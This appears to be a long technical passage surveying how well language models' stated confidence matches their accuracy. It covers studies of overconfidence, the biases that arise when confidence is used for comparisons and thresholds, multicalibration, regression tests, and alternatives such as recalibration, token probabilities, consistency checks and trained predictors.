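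Kale's definitions of the categories explain some of this difference. An answer counted as invented if the model "confidently generated" false facts, and as a knowledge gap if the model lacked the information or hedged between alternatives. Annotators who followed these definitions would have separated confident-sounding answers from hesitant ones, so a difference in stated confidence is unsurprising. The finding still matters because 0.758 is high for answers that were all wrong. Confidence fell by about eight points after the models had answered, but it should have fallen much further.

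Kale also compared ordinary trivia questions in English with 201 questions about local events in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Native Marathi speakers wrote the Maharashtra questions from local news published before the models' cutoffs.

| Model and questions | ECE before answering | ECE after answering | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, English trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
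| GPT-5.4, local Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, local Marathi | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

Both models were much worse calibrated on the local questions. Translating the trivia questions into Marathi changed the results far less, so language was not the main cause. But the local questions also differed in other ways, including how the annotators graded them, so unfamiliar content may not account for the whole gap.

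Answering the questions cut the calibration error by about a third on local questions but barely changed it on English trivia. Trying to answer may give a model evidence that it has little information to draw on. This would fit the findings from Gemma 3 27B, which seems to estimate its confidence as it finishes an answer.

### Tasks beyond a model's ability

A model may also have all the information a task requires and be unable to use it. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which chatbots had to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. On average, Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 sketches but identified only 0.93. Afterwards it estimated that it had identified 14.40, which corresponds to an average confidence of 72% with an accuracy below 5%.

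People in the study were also overconfident before the task, but they typically lowered their estimates afterward. Gemini was an extreme case. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as the human participants, and Anthropic's Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the other chatbots. The researchers collected their data over two years, using models that are now several generations old. Estimating a total score may also involve different information from rating confidence in a single answer.

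It is less clear that weaker models are generally more overconfident. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) argue that they are, and name the pattern after the theory that people with little skill tend to overestimate themselves. They gave four models 6,000 questions each.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 points |
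| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 points |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 points |

The argument depends largely on Kimi K2, whose reported accuracy is implausibly low. It supposedly scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where each question has four options and random guessing would score 25%. It also scored only 3.9% on trivia, yet it had the third-highest score for recalling news in Pęzik and colleagues' test. The low scores more likely come from a fault in reading or grading its answers than from a lack of knowledge. Without Kimi K2, the most accurate model is more overconfident than the second most accurate.

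Ghosh and Panday also report an impossible standard deviation of 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores with a mean of 86.0 cannot have a standard deviation above 34.7. They take the figure as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question. The study is therefore poor evidence both for Kimi K2's extreme overconfidence and for Haiku's ability to adjust.

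Evidence from very hard mathematics is more convincing. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated the probability that it could solve each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 61.7% and were never below 50%, but it solved only nine conjectures (10.3%). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, whereas always answering 10% would have scored about 0.09.

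The model's probabilities still ranked the conjectures usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved three of the eight conjectures to which it gave a probability in the 80s, but only two of the 42 to which it gave one in the 50s. Both success rates were far below the probabilities it gave, so it greatly underestimated how hard the conjectures were.

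## What goes wrong when confidence stands in for accuracy

The harm a miscalibrated score does depends on how people use it. The ratings of the open conjectures, for example, could help a mathematician decide which to try first, but would badly mislead one who took them as chances of success.

People commonly use confidence in place of accuracy in three ways. A company may automatically accept answers above a confidence threshold and have a person check the rest. A researcher who doesn't know which answers were correct may compare average confidence between groups or periods to find out where a model is less reliable. A chatbot may show readers its confidence to help them judge how far to trust an answer. All three uses can fail when something causes errors without lowering confidence.

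### The bias in a comparison

Let *b*(*z*) be mean confidence minus accuracy in group *z*, so that it is positive where the model is overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use the same quantity as their measure of overconfidence. By definition,

$$\mathrm{conf}(z) = \mathrm{acc}(z) + b(z)$$

Subtracting group 0 from group 1 gives

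$$\mathrm{conf}(1) - \mathrm{conf}(0) = \bigl[\mathrm{acc}(1) - \mathrm{acc}(0)\bigr] + \bigl[b(1) - b(0)\bigr]$$

When a researcher uses the difference in a model's confidence between two groups to estimate the difference in its accuracy, any difference in overconfidence biases the estimate. A model that is 20 points too confident in both groups still gives the right difference, because the errors cancel. But if it is perfectly calibrated in one group and 20 points too confident in the other, the estimate is off by 20 points.

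In *Not One Belief* (2026), a model's stated confidence averaged 28% when 59% of its answers were right. After an attempt to change its mind, its confidence averaged 10% and its accuracy was 44%. Its confidence was at least 30 points too low both times, but it fell by almost the same amount as accuracy (18 points compared with 15).

Michael and colleagues had 11 models guess the age at which a person of a given sex who had already reached a given age would die. The models also gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, which the researchers compared with the true probability from US life tables. Average confidence was too high for the one-year range (34.2%, compared with a true probability of 9.6%) and too low for the 20-year range (80.5%, compared with 92.0%). Between the two ranges, confidence rose only 56% as much as the true probability. Psychologists call this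 pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and it appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

Ranking models by their confidence can put a less accurate model ahead of a more accurate one. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading values from images of charts and tables. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was right 97.1% of the time with an average confidence of 89.3, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time with an average confidence of 97.8.

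| Comparison | Difference in confidence | Difference in accuracy | Difference in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| After persuasion, against before | −18 points | −15 points | −3 points |
| One-year lifespan range, against 20-year | −46.3 points | −82.4 points | +36.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, against Claude Fable 5 | +8.5 points | −12.8 points | +21.3 points |

The chart test had only 34 underlying questions. Gemini did worse on the one-step questions than on the two-step ones, which suggests a problem specific to some of the images. Whatever the cause, Gemini's confidence did not reflect its lower accuracy on the one-step questions.

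*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) reports a larger reversal. Six models had to match three handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but reported 67% confidence, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time and reported 88% confidence. Stated confidence differed far more between models than between one model's right and wrong answers. Lee used texts in which the youngest writer was the most formal, so formality, which often indicates an older writer, was misleading. The study used only three texts, so it cannot show how often such reversals happen.

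### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A model correctly answers 80% of questions about the period before its knowledge cutoff and 65% of questions about the period after it, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.78. Half the questions are about each period.

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| Confidence | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −0.02 | +0.13 |
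| Error rate among answers accepted at 0.7 | 20% | 35% |
| Confidence after recalibration | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Recalibrated confidence minus accuracy | −0.075 | +0.075 |

A researcher who compares the two periods by confidence finds no change, because the true change in accuracy (−0.15) and the change in bias (+0.15) add up to zero.

A company that accepts answers with a confidence of 0.7 or above accepts all of them both before and after the knowledge cutoff, but its error rate rises from 20% to 35%. If the company monitors only the scores, it won't notice the rise, because the average score and the share of accepted answers stay the same. A reader who takes a score of 78% at face value is about right before the cutoff but overestimates accuracy by 13 points after it.

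Lowering every score to 0.725, the average accuracy over both periods, makes average calibration perfect. It also brings the ECE to zero, because every answer has the same score. But the change makes the scores for the period before the cutoff worse, since they are now 7.5 points too low, and the scores for the later period are still 7.5 points too high.

Subtracting 0.055 from both averages also leaves the comparison as biased as before, because the difference between them stays the same. A threshold of 0.7 still accepts every answer, and a threshold of 0.75 would reject them all, including the earlier answers that are right 80% of the time.

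Even the average calibration depends on the mix of questions. If nine in ten new questions concern the period after the cutoff, average accuracy falls to 66.5%, and a confidence score of 0.725 is six percentage points too high overall.

### The same threshold in different models

A confidence threshold that works for one model can let through many more errors from another. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested models that assign a probability to each answer option. A threshold applies to these probabilities in the same way as to self-reported confidence. Three of the six models show the range.

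| Model | Answers at 0.90 or above, out of 1,273 | Error rate among them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 877 | 1.71% | 0.901 |
| Kev 4B | 199 | 3.02% | 0.784 |
| Solar Decide | 1,017 | 10.82% | 0.811 |

Solar Decide ranked its answers about as well as Kev 4B did, but its error rate on answers above the threshold was more than three times as high. It gave high probabilities so often that 80% of its answers cleared the threshold, compared with 16% of Kev 4B's.

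Underconfidence, by contrast, leads people to check answers that are already correct. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a confidence threshold of 0.90 would have sent 82 of GPT-6 Luna's answers to a person for checking, 37 in Spanish and 45 in English. Of these, 75 were correct and only seven were wrong.

Some confidence scores vary too little for a threshold to filter out many answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROC values of 0.527 to 0.683 for stated percentages. Only 3% to 13% of the ratings were below the ceiling, so a threshold could reject at most about one answer in eight.

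A confidence score may also fall on harder cases and still stay above the threshold. In *Says Who?* (Hicke, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o classified the narrative perspective of passages from Stephen King novels. The probability of its chosen label averaged 0.96 where human annotators agreed and 0.91 where they disagreed. At a threshold of 0.90, a typical disputed passage would still pass.

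### Calibration within groups

Average calibration can hide opposite errors in different groups, so *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applies two stricter requirements to language models. The simpler one, called group-conditional unbiasedness, is that *b*(*z*) be zero in every group that matters to the user. This removes the bias from comparisons between those groups, but it doesn't make a confidence threshold reliable within a group. Suppose that in one group, answers rated 0.9 are right only 80% of the time, while answers rated 0.6 are right 70% of the time. If there are equally many of each, the group's average confidence matches its accuracy, but anyone who accepts only the answers rated 0.9 gets twice as many errors as expected.

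Full conditional calibration therefore applies to every confidence level within every group *g*:

$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid c = p,\ \text{group } g) = p$$

The technical name is multicalibration. The groups may overlap, so a question can belong both to "medicine" and to "after the cutoff".

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives a real case of opposite errors that cancel. The researchers used a separate predictor to estimate whether answers from the open model Qwen3-8B were right, and corrected it for each topic. The corrected predictor looked well calibrated on computer-security answers it rated 70% to 80% likely to be right. The researchers then divided these answers by whether Qwen3-8B's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers.

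| Computer-security answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All answers rated 70% to 80% | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Several plausible answers considered | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Remaining answers | 76.4% | 90.6% |

Accuracy differed by about 41 points between the two groups, and confidence by less than one. This is one example, picked to illustrate the problem, so such a large gap may be unusual. Still, the gap remained after a correction by topic, which most users of a raw self-report would not attempt.

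No confidence score can be calibrated within every possible group, because the smallest groups contain a single answer that is either right or wrong. Users therefore have to choose the groups in advance. To compare forecasts before and after a knowledge cutoff, they need scores that are calibrated within each period. Calibration by industry or company size does not guarantee this.

### Testing confidence with paired regressions

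The formula suggests a test for anyone with a sample of answers whose correctness is known. Regress confidence on a set of cues, regress correctness on the same cues, and compare the coefficients. With *c* for confidence, *y* for correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), *x* for a cue such as readability and *z* for the period, the two equations are

$$c = \alpha_c + \beta_c x + \gamma_c z + \text{error}$$

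$$y = \alpha_y + \beta_y x + \gamma_y z + \text{error}$$

If *z* is the only cue, the difference γ<sub>c</sub> − γ<sub>y</sub> is exactly *b*(1) − *b*(0). In the invented example, γ<sub>y</sub> is −0.15 and γ<sub>c</sub> is 0, so the difference is 0.15. If other cues are included, the difference estimates the change in bias among cases that are alike in those cues.

If a cause of error doesn't affect the model's confidence, its coefficient is clearly different from zero for correctness and near zero for confidence. If a cue affects confidence but not correctness, the pattern is reversed. Equal coefficients mean that the bias is the same in both groups, though it may be large in both.

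Running a single regression with *c* − *y* as the outcome is easier, because it estimates the differences directly and gives their standard errors. Michael and colleagues did something similar when they regressed overconfidence on the difficulty of the lifespan questions. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does as questions get harder, and 1 means that it does not fall at all. The coefficient was 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3. The average was 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models.

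The coefficients are comparable only if both outcomes are on the same scale. Confidence from 0 to 100 has to be divided by 100. Logistic regression, a common choice for right-or-wrong outcomes, gives coefficients in log odds, which have to be converted to changes in probability. A forecast error in dollars can be put on the same scale only by setting a tolerance within which a forecast counts as right. Without one, only the signs and rough proportions of the coefficients can be compared, as in the earnings study.

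Correctness usually determines how many cases the test needs, because it varies much more than confidence does. The table uses the accuracies from the invented example and assumes that confidence scores have a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Cases in each period | 95% margin for the change in accuracy | 95% margin for the change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±12.2 points | ±2.8 points |
| 500 | ±5.5 points | ±1.2 points |
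| 2,000 | ±2.7 points | ±0.6 points |

About 135 cases in each period would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 65% four times out of five. Detecting a fall from 80% to 78% as often would take about 6,500 cases in each period. These figures assume independent cases. If the sample includes several answers to the same question, as Lee's and Sánchez's tests do, the standard errors have to account for the correlation between those answers.

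A finding that reported confidence did not change significantly means little without its confidence interval. Suppose accuracy fell by two points and the estimated change in reported confidence is zero. With 100 cases in each period, the interval runs from −2.8 to +2.8 points, so reported confidence may well have fallen by two points too. With 500 cases, the interval runs from −1.2 to +1.2 points, which rules out a two-point fall.

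It is also a mistake to conclude that confidence did not track a change in accuracy just because the change in accuracy was significant and the change in confidence was not. Accuracy might have fallen by 3 points, with a margin of error of 2, and confidence by 2 points, with a margin of error of 2.5. Only the fall in accuracy is significant, but the two estimates are just one point apart. The regression on *c* − *y* avoids this mistake because it directly tests the difference between the two changes.

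The test covers only the cues that someone thinks to include. A regression by topic would have missed the errors that Fedorova and colleagues found. Useful cues may come from how the model reached its answer as well as from the question. In another of Sánchez's tests, Claude Fable 5 searched a folder full of irrelevant documents. It was right 87.0% of the time when it answered freely and 71.6% when it had to answer because its search budget ran out.

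### When high confidence does mark accurate answers

Despite these problems, self-reported confidence can be informative. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10 with every answer. Average accuracy was 81.3%. Answers in the two most certain categories were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as uncertainty rose. Relying on only the most certain answers would have cut the average error rate roughly in half.

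Other studies found little or no relation between stated confidence and accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested numerical self-reports on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult questions, and found AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. In Lee's test, stated confidence was uncorrelated with correctness, or correlated in the wrong direction, in five of the six models.

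Much of the difference between these results may come from the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose another invented model is right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones. It gives every easy question a confidence of 0.95 and every hard one 0.65, so its confidence can't be used to tell which hard answers are wrong. The same model has an AUROC of 0.77 when half the questions are easy, but 0.50 on the hard questions alone.

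The questions in *Alvorada-Bench* varied widely in difficulty. Average accuracy was 93.9% in the human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics, and it ranged from 86.2% on the national exam to 61.4% on a military engineering institute's exam. Accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 94.6% across models, so if stronger models were also more confident, pooling their answers would further strengthen the relation between confidence and accuracy. Repeating Godoy's analysis for one model and one subject at a time would show how much confidence adds to knowing the model and subject. If the relation disappears, a user could do as well by sending all the mathematics questions to a person as by using confidence to choose which questions to send.

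The mix of questions cannot fully explain why stated confidence is a weak predictor of accuracy. In the study with SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, rescaled token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 for the same models and questions. In *Not One Belief*, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.564 before the persuasion, while three other measures reached about 0.85. Each study used the same mix of questions for every measure, so the weakness must lie in the self-report.

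Confidence can also help predict whether an answer is right when the difficulty of the question is already known. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) used two visual tasks whose difficulty the researchers could set exactly. On the task of judging differences in contrast, difficulty alone predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.952. Adding a confidence score, which was computed from the model's answer probabilities and not self-reported, raised the AUROC to 0.970. The gain was small because difficulty already predicted correctness so well, but confidence also predicted correctness among items of similar difficulty.

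Self-reports are therefore most useful for separating easy questions from hard ones, provided that the model can tell which are which. In the lifespan test, the prompt gave the required range, which showed how hard the question was. The reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. A model has no such cue when its errors come from a cause it does not recognise, such as stale background knowledge. A benchmark with many easy questions also overstates how useful self-reports are to an expert who asks only hard ones.

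### How readers respond to confident and longer answers

When people read an answer, a further error can come in between the model's confidence and their own:

$$\text{reader's confidence} - \text{accuracy} = (\text{reader's confidence} - \text{model's confidence}) + (\text{model's confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

Calibrating the model removes only part of the error, because people can still misjudge how likely its answers are to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, with explanations written by the models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token-probability confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The AUROC for participants' confidence was only 0.59 to 0.60, and their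 calibration was also much worse.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Wording strongly affected participants' trust, which was highest for "I am sure", lower for "I am somewhat sure" and lowest for "I am not sure". Participants also trusted long explanations (medians of 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and both more than a bare statement of the answer and its certainty.

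The extra text did not help the human readers find the errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. Length therefore clearly misled the readers, but the evidence that it affected GPT-4 Turbo's confidence in its earnings forecasts is weak.

These results also raise doubts about having non-experts check low-confidence answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants could replace the model's answer with their own. When they did, their answers were right 33% of the time, while the answers they replaced were right 39% of the time. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, so specialists would probably do better.

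How much readers trust a reply also depends on the language it is written in. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked them to either rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers multiplied how often participants relied on confident openings by the share of confidently worded answers that were wrong on a set of exam questions.

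| Language | Readers relied on confident wording | GPT-4o wrong when worded confidently | Product for GPT-4o | Product for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 25.2% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 34.2% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% | 47.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 55.0% |

The product estimates how often a reader given a confidently worded answer will rely on it and be wrong. It assumes that people are as likely to rely on wrong answers as on right ones. Participants never saw the answers, so they could not spot mistakes. People who see the whole reply may catch some, though those in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues caught few.

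Confident wording was somewhat informative in GPT-4o. The model was wrong on 19% of all the English questions, but on only 11% of those it answered in confident wording. Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on 33% of all the English questions and 36% of those it answered confidently, so its confident wording was no reason to trust an answer. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may word their answers differently.

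GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English. But the same bilingual readers were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging protected them less than it seemed to.

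## Corrections and alternatives to the raw self-report

Users can correct a model's misleading stated confidence using known answers, or replace it with a different measure. The earnings forecasts suggest two tests for either method. Its estimates should not depend on an invalid cue, such as sentence length, which may have influenced GPT-4 Turbo's confidence, but they should change when the model lacks information, as it does about events after its knowledge cutoff. Published comparisons rarely run either test, so judgments of a method often rely on reasoning about its design.

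### Recalibration

Recalibration takes a sample of answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and adjusts each score to match the accuracy of answers with similar scores. A common version, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

Here *c* is the original confidence, logit(*c*) is the logarithm of the odds *c*/(1 − *c*), and σ turns log odds back into a probability. Fitting takes seconds, so almost all of the work is marking answers.

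Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, applied Platt scaling to the stated confidence of Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model. The ECE fell from 0.07 to 0.009, but the AUROC stayed at 0.57 because rescaling does not change the order of the scores.

Marks for correctness need checking before they are used to recalibrate confidence scores. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, inspected every apparent error on 100 trivia questions. Of the 14 apparent errors by the model DeepSeek Flash, four were correct answers that automatic marking had rejected, and one was on a question with a disputed answer. A correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so recalibrating on such marks would push the scores too low.

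A correction that uses only the score fails both tests because it treats all answers with the same score alike. For the invented model that always reports 0.78, separate corrections for the periods before and after the cutoff would give the true accuracies, 0.80 and 0.65. A correction fitted before the cutoff and never updated would give 0.80 in both periods, which is 15 percentage points too high after the cutoff.

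The same idea works for cues. With *x* for the logarithm of sentence length and *z* for the period (0 before the cutoff, 1 after it), the formula becomes

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(c) + b + d\,x + g\,z\bigr)$$

If longer sentences raise confidence but not accuracy, *d* is negative and cancels the rise in confidence. *g* is also negative if accuracy falls after the knowledge cutoff but confidence does not.

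Estimating *g* requires marked answers from after the cutoff, and earnings forecasts made a year ahead can't be marked for a year. Small groups of answers also give imprecise corrections. With 100 marked answers and an accuracy of 65%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so an effect as small as that of sentence length in the earnings study would be too small to detect.

### Six scores for the same answers

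Because recalibration can't improve a poor ranking, Alves and Vermeersch also compared stated confidence with other scores. Gemma 2 2B answered 10,705 questions, 98.5% of them from SQuAD, a reading test where a supplied passage contains the answer. It then answered 8,724 questions from six other reading datasets that were not used to train any of the scores.

| Score | AUROC, familiar questions | AUROC, new datasets | Precision at 0.5, new datasets | Accepted at 95% accuracy, familiar | Accepted at 95% accuracy, new |
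|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on activations | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Predictor trained on text (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya, a model built to return probabilities | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Separate rating by the same model | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

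Precision is the share of correct answers among those with a score of at least 0.5. On the new datasets it was 0.88 for the predictor trained on activations, 0.76 for token probability and 0.65 for stated confidence. The share of answers that reached 0.5 also differed widely, at roughly 47%, 73% and 93% respectively. In the stated-confidence run, 60% of all answers were correct, so accepting every answer would have given a precision of 0.60.

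The last two columns are more useful to a company that wants to accept answers automatically, because they show the largest share it could accept while keeping 95% of the accepted answers correct. That share is zero when the company uses stated confidence to decide which answers to accept.

The study covers one small model, and both researchers work for the consultancy that funded it. Larger models may rate their own answers much more accurately. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, respectively. But that test kept only 99 questions, of which the models got nine and eight wrong, respectively.

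### Token probabilities

A token-probability score requires no extra work when a service supplies the probabilities, but its performance depends heavily on which tokens are included. Alves and Vermeersch reached an AUROC of 0.80 by taking the geometric mean over the short answer alone. When they averaged over the whole reply, including its formatting and an explanatory sentence, the AUROC fell to 0.64.

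A score based on token probabilities avoids errors that arise only when a model writes a number, such as GPT-4o's tendency to write 0.8, and it was the better filter in Chen and colleagues' trading test. It does not correct for a cue that makes the answer itself more probable. If longer sentences made GPT-4 Turbo assign a higher probability to its forecast, and not just write a higher confidence number, this score would rise too.

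Token probabilities can reveal that a model lacks information when a question exposes the gap, as GPT-4o's did for stock-index returns. But they can miss outdated facts. A model trained on thousands of texts that name a company's chief executive will still give that name a high probability after the company has replaced her.

### A separate rating step

Another option is to show the model its finished answer in a new request and ask how likely it is to be right. This takes one more call and works with closed models. For Gemma 2 2B, it raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.72. But nearly all the ratings had the same value, and only 13 different values appeared, which left few places to set a threshold.

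Stronger models gained less. Meyer and colleagues compared the two kinds of rating with agreement among repeated answers.

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash AUROC | DeepSeek Flash ECE | Claude Sonnet 5 AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Separate rating | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

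There were so few errors that the differences in AUROC between the two kinds of rating may be due to chance. DeepSeek Flash became clearly underconfident in the second step, rating answers at 0.776 on average when 91% of them were right.

Meyer and colleagues then asked for the separate rating in two other ways, once on a scale from 0 to 100 and once as the probability that the answer was wrong. The answers stayed the same, so the wording was by design an invalid cue to whether they were correct. Ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and four to nine of the 99 answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A company that accepted answers at that threshold would have treated those answers differently because of the change in phrasing.

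These rates are uncertain because the sample is small, and four changes in 99 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 10%. Claude Sonnet 5 also ran at its default level of randomness, so some of its ratings might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Averaging over several wordings would reduce the problem but require more calls.

Asking the same model again gives it no new information about events after its cutoff. A separate rating can catch stale knowledge only if the rater has later training data, web search or another source the first model lacked. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models gave extra confidence to their own replies, and a separate request can present the answer as the user's to avoid this.

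### Agreement among repeated answers

Measuring agreement requires one more call for each repeated answer. A cue that changes only the written rating doesn't affect how many answers match, so agreement does well on the first test. For a numerical forecast, the spread of the repeated forecasts would replace exact matches.

Agreement between the original answer and three extra answers was the weakest ranking signal in Meyer and colleagues' test. The score has only four possible values, so many answers tie. More seriously, all three extra answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Averaging agreement with stated confidence did not reliably help.

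Outdated facts should produce errors like these. Suppose a model correctly learned who a company's chief executive was and gives that name 97% of the time. The chance that three more answers all match the first is then 0.97³, or 91%. If the company appoints someone else after the cutoff, the model's weights do not change, so the chance is still 91% even though the name is now wrong. More samples don't help, because they all draw on the same training data. This conclusion follows from how sampling works. Meyer and colleagues did not test facts that change over time.

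Guesses about facts the model never learned are easier to catch, because they tend to differ from one answer to the next. If a model picked at random among ten names each time, three more answers would all match the first only about once in a thousand tries.

In the 2026 blog post *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an engineer asked four models to work out the total playing time of eight sports leagues, five times each in two separate runs, with web search on. Stable answers were usually accurate, with an R² of 0.94 between stability and accuracy. The correlation is partly built in, because one wrong answer among four right ones lowers both measures. Some of the exceptions came from little-known leagues, where a model did not know the number of games and consistently guessed too high.

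The post recommends first asking the model a simple question on the same topic with web search off, and not relying on the model for that topic if it cannot answer. This tests directly for missing information, but it works best with models that admit when they don't know. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 13% of simple questions about dates after its cutoff and ChatGPT-5-mini answered none, whereas Gemini 3 Flash answered 69%, almost always wrongly. A user would therefore have to check whether the answer is correct, not just whether the model gave one. The post is an informal exploration of one topic, so its percentages are only a rough guide.

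### Trained predictors

A trained predictor uses information other than the self-report to estimate the probability that an answer is right. The best one in the table is a logistic regression on the 2,304 activations at the last token of Gemma's reply. Alves and Vermeersch fitted it to about 75,000 answers, which a program had graded against reference answers. Collecting the activations took six hours on one graphics processor, and fitting the regression took less than two minutes. The method mainly requires graded answers and access to the model's internals. For closed models, a predictor can use the text of the passage, question and answer instead, but it ranked answers less well.

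At the 95% target, the activation-based predictor accepted 62.1% of the familiar answers. The rest went to human reviewers, and 43% of those were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

The predictor's ranking of answers held up better on the new datasets than its threshold did. AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83, but the share of answers it could accept at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even with a threshold chosen on the new answers. The new questions were harder, with 65% of answers correct compared with 81% before, and the predictor was also worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On one dataset, built from school textbooks, a threshold of 0.5 rejected almost four-fifths of the correct answers.

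A predictor trained on graded answers can learn to discount invalid cues. If sentence length is unrelated to correctness in those answers, training should give it little weight. The predictor can also learn to account for missing information, but only if the graded cases include some where information was missing. If all the cases predate the knowledge cutoff, it can't learn from them how much accuracy falls afterward.

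The comparison is weak evidence on this, because nearly all its questions came with a passage that contained the answer. The exception was 164 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where Gemma had to rely on its own knowledge. On these, the activation-based predictor had an AUROC of 0.62 and a separate rating had 0.66, but the sample was too small to show which was better. The predictor's large lead on reading questions may therefore not carry over to questions that test what a model knows.

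### Training the model to state better confidence

A further possibility is to change the model so that the number it writes is more accurate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a factual paragraph. In one version, a copy of the original model graded each sentence against supporting documents, and reinforcement learning rewarded scores that matched the grades. With the confidence *c* and the grade *f* both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the core of the reward is

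$$f \log c + (1 - f)\log(1 - c)$$

The logarithmic score, which is the natural log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is highest on average when confidence equals the true rate of correctness. If 70% of a certain kind of sentence are right, a confidence of 0.7 scores −0.61 on average, while a confidence of 0.95 scores −0.93 because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident errors.

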